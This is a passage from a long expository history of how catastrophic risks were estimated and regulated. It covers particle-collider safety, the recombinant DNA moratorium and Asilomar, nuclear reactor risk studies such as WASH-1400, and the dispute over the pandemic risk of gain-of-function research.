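For larger colliders, at least part of the analysis would have to be redone. CERN has studied a successor to the LHC, the Future Circular Collider, that could eventually collide protons at around 100 TeV, compared with the LHC's design energy of 14 TeV. Some cosmic-ray collisions with the Earth are known to exceed 100 TeV by the same measure, so such collisions already occur naturally, but they become rarer as the energy rises. Dar and colleagues faced this problem when they considered the LHC's collisions between lead nuclei, at about 30 times RHIC's energy. On the same worst-case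 assumptions, their safety margin was some 53,000 times smaller than for RHIC. That would weaken the ten-year bound from 2 in 100 million to about 1 in 1,000, and they advised finding better limits or relying more on theory.

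## Recombinant DNA: a moratorium followed by tests of the hazard

Physicists could not test a collider disaster on a smaller, safer scale, so they relied on theory and on evidence from space. Molecular biologists in the 1970s had much weaker theory but a better chance of testing the hazard. They had learned to make recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms, and to grow it in bacteria. Nobody knew whether a bacterium carrying genes from a virus or an animal could spread disease. The biologists postponed some experiments, agreed on precautions for the rest, and relaxed those precautions as evidence came in.

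### The 1974 letter

Concern about recombinant DNA began in 1971, when the laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One proposed step would have put the hybrid into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium with strains that live in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed that step.

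Some frequency data existed for SV40. Manufacturers had grown early polio vaccine in monkey kidney cells, and several million people received vaccine that contained the virus. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the later controversy, records that by 1973 there was no sign of a change in their cancer rate. But those people had received the virus in a vaccine, not in a gut bacterium that might keep copying its genes.

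In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made the technique easy. They cut DNA with a single enzyme that left ends that would stick together, and joined the pieces into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. Researchers who heard Boyer describe the work that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

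The committee answered in July 1974 with a public letter. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. For a third type, joining animal DNA to plasmids, the committee asked only that researchers think carefully first. It also asked NIH to oversee tests of the hazard and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the next year.

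The letter proposed a moratorium until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to stop the molecules spreading. The signatories wrote that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt would delay worthwhile research. No law required the moratorium, but Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists universally observed it.

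### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They had to decide whether to end the pause with very little data to guide them. Three working groups had prepared proposals. The plasmid group wanted an elaborate system of categories and controls. The animal virus group proposed, in two pages, that most work go ahead under existing rules for moderately risky tumour viruses. Andrew Lewis, a member of that group, dissented because he wanted the experiments to wait for safer carriers of the foreign DNA. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now called for ending the pause without the plasmid group's restrictions.

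The discussion had been mostly about keeping organisms inside the laboratory until the Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner urged biologists to design bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside it. The idea helped to break the deadlock. On the last morning the participants voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards. Just before lunch they approved a provisional statement, with four or five people against, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen.

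In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) proposed as their main principle that containment should match the estimated risk. They admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they recommended that protection start high and change as scientists learned more. They still wanted scientists to defer a few experiments, such as cloning genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

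### Setting a safety level with no accidents to go by

In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines that turned this principle into a detailed scheme. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, describes two scales. The physical scale ran from P1, which meant ordinary good laboratory practice, through P2 and P3, which added safety cabinets and low air pressure to keep organisms in, to P4, an isolated facility built for maximum containment. The biological scale applied to *E. coli*:

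- EK1 was K-12, a standard laboratory strain that does not usually settle in the human bowel, with ordinary plasmids or bacterial viruses to carry the DNA.
- EK2 was a version that geneticists had weakened further, for instance by making it depend on special nutrients or die on contact with bile, and had tested in the laboratory.
- EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

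Every permitted experiment with *E. coli* needed a level on both scales. The table gives some of the requirements for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers insert a mixture of fragments from all of an organism's DNA.

| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 | EK1 |
| Plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
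| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Primates | P4, or P3 with EK3 | EK2, or EK3 with P3 |

The committee that wrote the guidelines had no accidents to count, so it ranked experiments by how harm might come about. Primate DNA ranked highest because it was the most likely to contain viruses that infect people, or genes that would act in the human body. Embryonic tissue sometimes got a lower containment level because it is less likely than adult tissue to contain viruses. DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* ranked lowest because those combinations had presumably occurred in nature. Researchers who purified a fragment to 99% and showed that it contained no harmful genes could lower either physical (P) or biological (EK) containment by one step. For bird DNA, that meant going from P3 with EK2 to either P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1.

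This gave a ranking by level of concern but no probability of harm. Containment was easier to measure, because a laboratory can test how many weakened bacteria survive outside their special conditions without knowing whether the genes they carry are dangerous. The two kinds of barrier also back each other up. If one batch in a thousand escaped, and one escape in a thousand led to surviving bacteria, the chance of both would be one in a million, provided the failures were independent.

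The guidelines temporarily prohibited six kinds of experiment, including any deliberate release of recombinant organisms. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They applied only to research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982), but that was most of the field. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* notes that NIH could enforce them by withholding funding.

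### Testing the conjecture

Putting off experiments also put off learning about the hazard because, as Fredrickson observes, the experiments that might be dangerous were the ones that would eventually have to supply the answers. Researchers could find part of the answer by studying one link at a time in the chain of events that would lead to harm. Two British bacteriologists had already presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. In 1977, participants at a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, dismissed the idea that K-12 could easily become a dangerous gut pathogen.

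Mark Israel, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at NIH tested whether bacteria carrying the complete DNA of a tumour virus could infect an animal with that virus. They chose polyoma, which infects mice, causes tumours in newborn rodents and does not appear to infect people. They inserted its DNA into a plasmid in weakened *E. coli*, then fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. Antibodies against polyoma in a mouse's blood would show that the virus had infected it.

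The researchers published their results in *Science* in 1979. The living bacteria infected none of the mice. The viral DNA still caused infections when the researchers cut it out of the plasmid and injected it, so damage to the DNA did not explain the result. In a companion experiment that used a bacterial virus to carry the DNA, some preparations with two copies of the polyoma genome joined end to end did infect mice, though far less readily than polyoma itself.

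The guidelines required stricter containment for cloning the DNA of an animal virus in *E. coli* (P4, or P3 with EK3) than for handling live polyoma, which laboratories could do under conditions equivalent to P2. But the experiment suggested that the viral DNA was much less infectious in *E. coli* than the live virus was. It covered only one virus, however, and could not show what a bacterium with a toxin gene would do.

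NIH had already begun to relax the rules. A revision issued in December 1978 and effective the next month lowered the requirements for many experiments with *E. coli*. The polyoma results strengthened the case for relaxing the rules further. In January 1980 NIH moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern, and it loosened the rules again over the next few years.

The clean safety record was a small part of the argument. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the affair in the magazine Distillations, describes an unpublished letter in which Berg cited more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. He drafted it in 1978. By the rule of three, 250 harmless studies are compatible with a risk of up to 1.2% per study, which would be intolerable if the harm were an epidemic. The biological evidence was stronger. K-12 survives poorly in the gut, recombinant bacteria tend to lose out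 to their unmodified relatives, and genes turned out to move between species in nature. By 1995 Berg and Singer could cite millions of experiments without incident. Two million would lower the upper limit on the risk to 1.5 in a million per experiment, if the experiments were comparable and somebody would have noticed any harm.

Several features of this hazard let biologists test it in small steps. The feared harm was an infection, so they could look for it in mice and get an answer within weeks. They could choose a virus that was dangerous to mice but not to people. They could also weaken the bacteria before adding DNA that might be dangerous. This precaution mattered because an escaped organism can multiply, so even a small experiment could cause a large accident. Researchers cannot test mirror bacteria this way without first making the organism they are worried about.

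### The Cambridge review

The journalists at Asilomar brought the question to a much wider public. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory, and the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Al Vellucci, warned that its scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. After a hearing, the city council voted for a three-month moratorium and set up a review board of residents. The board, which included a nun, an engineer and a community activist, visited laboratories, staged a debate between two Nobel laureates and heard more than 100 hours of testimony.

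On the board's advice, Cambridge became the first city to legislate on recombinant DNA, in effect writing the NIH guidelines into local law. Residents with no stake in the research had reached nearly the same conclusions as the scientists. This is some evidence that the guidelines were reasonable, though the board started from the NIH text. It also suggests that lay people could follow the argument well enough to judge it. By 1978, members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, but none of the restrictive ones became law.

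### Were the scientists right to stop, and right to decide?

Some critics complain that the scientists at Asilomar discussed only safety, not the ethics of altering plants, animals and people. Berg and Singer reply that this was deliberate, because the meeting had little time, the applications were remote, and public health was more urgent. That is a fair defence of a four-day agenda, but a less convincing reason to let the same group set the terms of the debate. Alexander Capron, a law professor, told the meeting that weighing risks against benefits was a social decision that scientists were not competent to make alone.

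A related complaint is that the scientists judged their own work. Berg chose the final list of participants. The activist group Science for the People sent the conference an open letter, whose signatories included molecular biologists, asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* adds that careers in science can depend on exploiting discoveries quickly, so researchers may weigh the risks differently from most working people. After Asilomar, Rowe, who helped to run the polyoma tests, also sat on the committee that wrote the NIH guidelines.

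These scientists, though, stopped their own experiments before anyone forced them to, when self-interest would have favoured carrying on. They also had a motive for appearing responsible. On the third evening, lawyers warned participants about their liability for accidents and possible government control, and Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's legacy is this model of scientific self-regulation rather than its particular rules. Luis Campos, a historian who was organising a fiftieth-anniversary summit at Asilomar in 2025, told Distillations that people facing AI should recover the feeling of a moment when the science was unsettled and experts were still changing their minds.

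By 1977 Watson was attacking the moratorium from the other side, calling it a "silly emotional response" and comparing it to the rush to build fallout shelters. Later evidence supports his view that the danger was small. Berg came to agree that the early fears were unwarranted, and wrote in a letter to Senator Harrison Schmitt that society had more to fear from government intrusion in research than from recombinant DNA (Berg, 1979). But he still defended the original decision, explaining that the signatories had not been convinced that disaster was close and had wanted to examine the question before going ahead at full speed.

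Berg's argument is stronger than Watson's. Watson's strongest evidence came from work done after the 1974 letter, which he had signed himself. The pause also disrupted little research, since it lasted seven months and covered two types of experiment. The rules that followed disrupted more. In January 1977, some work with primate DNA could be done only in the few P4 laboratories because no EK3 system existed yet. Berg, who was arguing against new legislation at the time, complained that experiments had to wait for months of review and that leading American scientists were moving their work abroad, but he gave no overall estimate of the burden.

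The field still grew quickly. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, the year of the guidelines, and by early 1980 NIH was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects. Useful products arrived later than scientists had predicted at Asilomar, but Berg and Singer attributed the delay to the difficulty of the experiments.

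## Nuclear reactors: accident rates calculated before there was a record

Before any commercial nuclear reactor had melted its core, engineers tried to calculate how often one would. Like the biologists who fed bacteria to mice, they could test individual steps toward the accident they feared, because pumps and valves fail often enough to count. They combined the failure rates of the parts to get a rate for meltdowns. Several cores have melted since, so people can now compare the calculated rate with events.

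Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the waste products inside it go on decaying. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt, and radioactive material may escape.

### Damage estimates without a probability

American regulators first relied on distance. In the late 1940s a committee led by Edward Teller, who had also worked on atmospheric ignition, proposed an empty zone around each reactor, with a radius in miles of 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a history for the US nuclear regulator, applies the rule to a 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington state, and gets a radius of five miles (0.01 × √250,000). The committee said that ignorance made such caution necessary. The rule could be applied without estimating a probability, but it soon proved unworkable even at the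 isolated Hanford site.

In 1957 Congress was preparing a law on liability for nuclear accidents and wanted to know how bad one could be. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, produced *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740. Its worst case was 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. After polling experts, the AEC put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). It admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure, according to Wellock (2021) in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Some experts refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that a meaningful one existed.

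Private insurers would not cover a loss of that size. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addressed this without settling how likely such an accident was. Operators of large plants had to buy as much cover as insurers would sell, which was then $60 million. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the act capped total liability for an accident at $560 million. That was 8% of the property damage in WASH-740's worst case, so the public would have borne most of the loss from such an accident.

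Reactors had grown by 1965, and an update that year raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC wanted a low probability to set beside this figure. One contractor, working from very little operating data, could say only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which allowed up to two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another estimate, based partly on judgement, ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶. The regulatory staff thought the estimates useless, and the AEC withheld the update until 1973.

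Officials had relied on the containment building, the strong shell around a reactor, to hold in radioactive material in any accident. In 1966 experts realised that a molten core in one of the new, larger reactors might break through it. Safety now depended on a meltdown being unlikely, so the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) needed to know the probability of one more than ever. Its staff adopted an informal goal of no more than one major accident in a million reactor-years. Confirming from experience that reactors met this goal would take three million accident-free reactor-years.

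### From a leaking pipe to a melted core

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a new calculation. The Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, took three years and employed nearly 60 experts, who examined two plants in detail: Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

1. Choose an initiating event, the fault that starts the accident. Suppose a cooling pipe leaks once in 100 reactor-years.
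2. Draw an event tree, which runs forward from the leak and branches wherever a safety system can work or fail. Here emergency water must reach the core, and then a second system must carry the heat away. The core melts if either fails.
3. Draw a fault tree for each failure, which runs backward to its causes. Emergency water fails to arrive if both of two pumps fail, or if a valve on their shared pipe sticks shut.
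4. Find failure rates for the components. Suppose each pump fails once in 100 demands, and the valve and the heat-removal system each fail once in 10,000.
5. Multiply where several things must all fail, and add where any one failure is enough. Both pumps fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Adding the valve gives 2 in 10,000.

The path with no emergency water therefore has a rate of 0.01 × 0.0002, or two in a million per reactor-year. The path where water arrives but heat removal fails adds about one in a million. The total is three in a million, or one melt in about 330,000 reactor-years. A full study repeats this calculation for other initiating events and adds up the results. In an official review of WASH-1400, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) estimated that a real reactor has perhaps billions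 of possible paths, so analysts have to decide which to leave out.

The method is attractive because engineers can learn from small failures. Suppose an accident requires three independent failures, each with a 1 in 100 chance per demand. In 10,000 demands, engineers would see each single failure about 100 times and each pair about once, but the chance of a full accident would be only 1%.

### One cause, many failures

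Multiplying the two pumps' failure rates is correct only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose one pump failure in ten comes from a maintenance mistake that the crew has made on both pumps. That mistake alone disables both with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, ten times the original figure for the pair. With independent failures included, the core-melt rate rises from three in a million to about 13 in a million. A third identical pump would barely help if the crew made the same mistake on it too.

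When a single cause disables several components, engineers usually call it a common-cause failure. General Electric put the chance of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than 1 in 400 trillion, while other experts put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Common-cause failures explain the difference. At a West German reactor, a single type of defect had already disabled the relays that were supposed to trigger a shutdown.

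Rasmussen's team tried to allow for shared causes, but not always well. In one case, they calculated the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, the probability of all three failing would be 10⁻¹². If one failure in 100 affected all three, it would be 10⁻⁶. The team multiplied these two figures and took the square root, which gave 10⁻⁹. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". A simple average of the two figures is about 500 times higher.

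In March 1975, before the team had published its final report, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. The fire knocked out systems meant to back each other up. The operators kept water in the reactor with a pump designed for another purpose, and the core was not damaged.

The final report included a calculation of how close the plant had come to a melt. Four relief valves had failed after five and a half hours. The team treated the timing as random and calculated a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. In fact, the valves ran on compressed air and failed because their shared tank had run out. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

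### The estimate and the retreat from it

The AEC had expected the study to confirm that a serious accident was a one-in-a-million event, but the draft of August 1974 put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, and the final report put it at about 1 in 20,000. The final report also concluded that most melts would do much less harm than WASH-740 had led people to fear.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC as regulator, published the final report in October 1975. Its executive summary compared 100 nuclear plants with other hazards, and found the other hazards about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. The comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident, not later deaths from cancer. It also set an uncertain calculation for reactors beside figures for hazards such as air crashes, for which good records exist.

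After complaints in Congress, the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics and defenders of the study. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were sure that its error margins were "greatly understated". The study team had claimed to be accurate to within a factor of five, which meant a rate between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000. Some of the team's assumptions exaggerated the danger. They gave operators little credit for improvising, for example, as operators had at Browns Ferry. Other assumptions understated the danger, especially those about failures with a shared cause. The team had also applied results from two reactors to about 100, although many of the others lacked an automatic device that cut the calculated risk from one type of accident tenfold.

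The reviewers did not object to using expert judgement where data were missing. They noted that the final odds on racehorses match the results remarkably well over time. They were more worried about events that nobody had experienced, such as a reactor vessel bursting.

The operating record was also too short to show whether the study's estimate was right. Large commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt, so the rule of three gave an upper bound of 1 in 100 per reactor-year, 200 times the estimate. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the study's method could ever justify high confidence in a rate far below the limit set by experience.

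The NRC accepted the review's findings. On 18 January 1979 its chairman sent Congress a statement withdrawing any endorsement of the executive summary (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, but it supported wider use of the method. Its staff could use the numbers to compare designs, though not as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. Misled by ambiguous instruments, the operators turned off pumps needed to cool the core, part of which melted. The containment held, and people outside received no significant dose of radiation.

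### Five melts where the study implied one

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the expected number of core melts is one. Five cores have melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. The comparison depends on what people count.

| What is counted | Number | Approximate reactor-years | Observed rate | Number expected at 1 in 20,000 |
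|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melted cores, worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 |
| Accidents, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 |
| Melted cores, plus three earlier or smaller partial melts | 8 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 |
| Melted cores, United States only | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.25 |

Fukushima counts as three core melts in an estimate of how likely a given reactor is to melt, but as one event in an estimate of how often the world will have such an accident. The choice also affects how strongly the record counts against the study's predicted rate. If that rate were right and melts were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%. But the three melts at Fukushima were not independent, because one tsunami caused them all. The chance of three or more separate accidents would be about 8%, so the record is much weaker evidence against the study when Fukushima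 counts once.

The third row adds Fermi 1 near Detroit, where some fuel melted in 1966, and two similar accidents at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980. These reactors used liquid sodium or gas as a coolant, whereas Rasmussen's team had studied reactors cooled by ordinary water. Chernobyl was also a very different design. A defender of the study can reasonably exclude all four accidents, and might count only reactors in the United States. That leaves one melt in 5,000 reactor-years, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900, so the American record can neither confirm nor refute the prediction.

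Excluding Fukushima is harder to justify. The study covered faults that begin inside a plant running at full power, and the tsunami came from outside. But the team had concluded that earthquakes and fires added a negligible amount to the overall risk. Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced, and in 1978 they included tsunamis in a list of shared causes that plants should guard against. The omission was a form of argument failure, since a fault tree with a missing branch can give the wrong total even when every multiplication is right.

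Operators and regulators also altered plants after each accident, so an average over several decades may overstate the present danger. The record since Fukushima is still too short to confirm this. Roughly 6,000 reactor-years have passed without another meltdown, so by the rule of three the rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,000 reactor-years.

On any of these counts, the observed rate is between three and eight times the predicted one. The industry's main technical defence, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, prepared by the contractor Science Applications, had instead concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high. It also found the error margins too small by a factor of 13, and agreed with the reviewers on that point. The observed 1 in 4,000 lies at the edge of the study's stated range, so a moderately wider margin would have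 covered it comfortably.

### Finding the weak points

Defenders of WASH-1400 now mostly cite its account of how reactors fail. Designers had concentrated on the sudden rupture of the largest cooling pipe. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, human error and failures of several parts from a shared cause contributed more to the risk. Wellock argues that the study was valuable because it showed experts what they had not known about safety.

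Three Mile Island supports this argument. The accident was a small leak that human error made worse, although the team had studied a different make of reactor and had not traced that exact sequence. The team had also identified a total loss of alternating-current power as an important danger. The NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988, and the tsunami at Fukushima caused such a loss. The largest contributor to the calculated melt risk at Surry's type of reactor was a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow only one way. The affected plants had already dealt with it by the time of the Lewis review.

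A ranking of weak points can be right even when the total is wrong. If an analyst has set every failure rate too low by a similar factor, the most dangerous path will usually still rank first. But the ranking will omit any path that nobody has drawn. Robert Budnitz, one of the Lewis reviewers, said in 2015 that the study had missed no important accident sequences. That is fair for faults inside the plant, but too generous if it includes floods and earthquakes. Bartel notes that later studies added these external events and accidents at less than full power.

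The ranking was useful only if somebody acted on it. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation still gave too little attention to small leaks and human error. Six months later, both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island.

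## Gain-of-function research: pauses, disputed estimates and a funding ban

Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other microbe in ways that could make it more harmful or help it spread. Supporters hope to learn how dangerous strains evolve and to design vaccines before they are needed, while critics fear that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic. Researchers have estimated that risk by multiplying probabilities along a chain of events, much as engineers estimated the risk of a core melt. Their published estimates differ by a factor of millions. The US government has paused the research, reviewed it, and banned federal funding for part of it without settling which estimate is right.

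People who work with dangerous microbes sometimes catch them, and health authorities have counted some of the cases, so there are some data on the first part of the chain. In 2003 and 2004 the SARS virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. The Beijing infections spread to several other people, one of whom died, before health workers stopped the outbreak.

No pandemic is generally agreed to have been caused by an enhanced pathogen. The closest precedent is the H1N1 influenza that spread around the world in 1977. It was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, so many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. But it was an old virus that nobody had made more dangerous.

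### The pauses of 2012 and 2014

In 2011 two research groups reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which respond to influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier led the group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 rarely spreads from person to person, but it had killed about 60% of the people with confirmed infections.

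In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced they would stop such work for 60 days. Like the signatories of the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, they acted voluntarily and wanted time for discussion. The pause lasted a year, until they thought governments had had time to review their rules. Unlike the recombinant DNA moratorium, it did not lead to a test of the hazard, because nobody can ethically test whether an altered influenza virus spreads between people.

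The second pause followed a run of accidents at US government laboratories in 2014. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and sent out an influenza sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the main campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). None of the accidents made anyone ill or involved an enhanced pathogen, but they suggested that even well-funded laboratories make basic mistakes.

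That October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. NIH halted 21 projects but later exempted 10. The pause lasted three years.

### From one infection to a pandemic

The best-known estimate came out during the second pause. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a health security specialist at Johns Hopkins, published it in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). Their calculation has three steps:

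1. Find how often somebody in a laboratory becomes infected. American high-containment laboratories had reported four infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory running for one year), which is about 0.2% per laboratory-year.
2. Multiply by the chance that one infected worker starts a pandemic. There was no record for this, so Lipsitch and Inglesby used models of how influenza spreads, which gave answers from 5% to 60%. The chance of a pandemic is then between 0.01% and 0.12% per laboratory-year.
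3. Multiply by the number of deaths. Past influenza pandemics suggest that very roughly two billion people would catch the virus. If it killed 1% of them, 20 million people would die. If it killed 60%, like H5N1 in its confirmed cases, 1.2 billion would.

The low figures give 0.0001 × 20 million, or 2,000 expected deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work. The high figures give 0.0012 × 1.2 billion, or about 1.4 million.

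| Link | Evidence | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | Counts of accidents | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1 |
| Chance that an infection starts a pandemic | Models of spread | 5% | 60% | 12 |
| People infected | Past pandemics | 2 billion | 2 billion | 1 |
| Share of them who die | Other influenza strains | 1% | 60% | 60 |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | Product of the above | 2,000 | 1.4 million | 720 |

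The first link is less certain than it looks in the table. A count of four infections is compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.5%. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a second set of records, from one NIH institute's own laboratories, with three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. At that rate, a laboratory with ten full-time workers would expect an infection every ten years, fifty times as often as the first set of records implies.

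Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He objected that an average over American laboratories was a poor guide to the risk at his own, which was built specially for this research. His laboratory had H5N1 vaccine and antiviral drugs available for its staff, and plans to isolate anyone exposed. Also, none of the infections in the American figures involved a virus. After allowing for these differences, he calculated that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years, which is more than twice the age of the universe.

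Lipsitch and Inglesby's range implies one pandemic every 800 to 10,000 laboratory-years, so the two sides differ by a factor of roughly 3 million to 40 million. The gap comes entirely from their estimates of how often a worker is infected and how often the infection gets out, not from how deadly the virus would be.

Fouchier's complaint about averages is fair, since a modern laboratory with a single purpose and vaccinated staff could well be ten or even a hundred times safer than the average. But going from one infection in 500 laboratory-years to one escape in 33 billion requires a 66-million-fold reduction, or nearly eight independent tenfold improvements. Reactor engineers learned to distrust that kind of multiplication. A worker who doesn't notice an exposure won't report it, go into isolation or take antiviral drugs, so one oversight defeats three safeguards.

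Fouchier's estimate is also so small that the chance of an error in his reasoning could outweigh it. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that he made a serious error, and that if he did, the true risk is at the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. That possibility alone contributes a risk of one in ten million per year, more than 3,000 times his estimate.

For anyone who decides by expected value, the decision depends on which estimate they use. If the 1918 influenza pandemic killed 50 million people, influenza pandemics have killed about 500,000 people a year on average over the past century, nearly all of them in 1918. A laboratory with an expected toll of 2,000 deaths a year would have to prevent 0.4% of pandemic deaths to offset its own, which would be difficult for one laboratory but perhaps not impossible. At 1.4 million expected deaths a year, the research would be expected to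 kill more people than it saved even if it ended influenza pandemics altogether. On Fouchier's figure, the expected toll is less than one death in 25 years, so almost any benefit would justify the work.

Experience can't show which estimate is right any time soon. By the rule of three, it would take 30,000 laboratory-years without a pandemic to bring the upper bound on the risk per laboratory-year down to one in 10,000, the low end of the range Lipsitch and Inglesby proposed.

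### The commissioned assessment

The government had paused funding partly to get this calculation done properly. NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, whose final report in 2016 ran to more than 1,000 pages. Gryphon mostly compared enhanced strains with natural ones and did not try to estimate how likely a pandemic was. It had too little data on how often people make mistakes in laboratories to predict the absolute rate of accidents.

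American nuclear regulators had retreated in the same way when they gave up the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of total risk but kept using its method to compare designs. Comparing experiments can show which would add the most danger. The government's biosecurity advisers concluded from the assessment that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. But a comparison cannot show whether even the safest of these experiments is safe enough.

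The missing data on accidents is the only gap that governments could have closed by keeping better records, and they have been slow to do it. NIH's accident-reporting rules are still part of its guidelines on recombinant DNA, which succeeded the 1976 version, so they don't cover work with unmodified natural pathogens. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed replacement rules that would cover this work. Institutions would have to report every confirmed or potential laboratory infection, every loss of containment that might endanger the community, and every incident at the two highest containment levels. Near misses are common enough to count, as pump failures are in a reactor, so a few years of these reports could considerably narrow the uncertainty about the first link. Public comment closed in October, and the proposal is still a draft.

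NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. From then on, a committee in its parent department, Health and Human Services, had to review any proposal likely to create an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Only a handful of projects reached the committee, which critics took as a sign that NIH was screening too loosely. Under a broader policy issued in May 2024, NIH expected researchers to check their own work against two categories of risk, both at the proposal stage and throughout the project. The second category covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. COGR, an association of research universities, explained that such work would need approval from a departmental committee as well as from the funder.

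The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. President Trump signed an order to replace it the day before.

### Covid-19 as a possible incident

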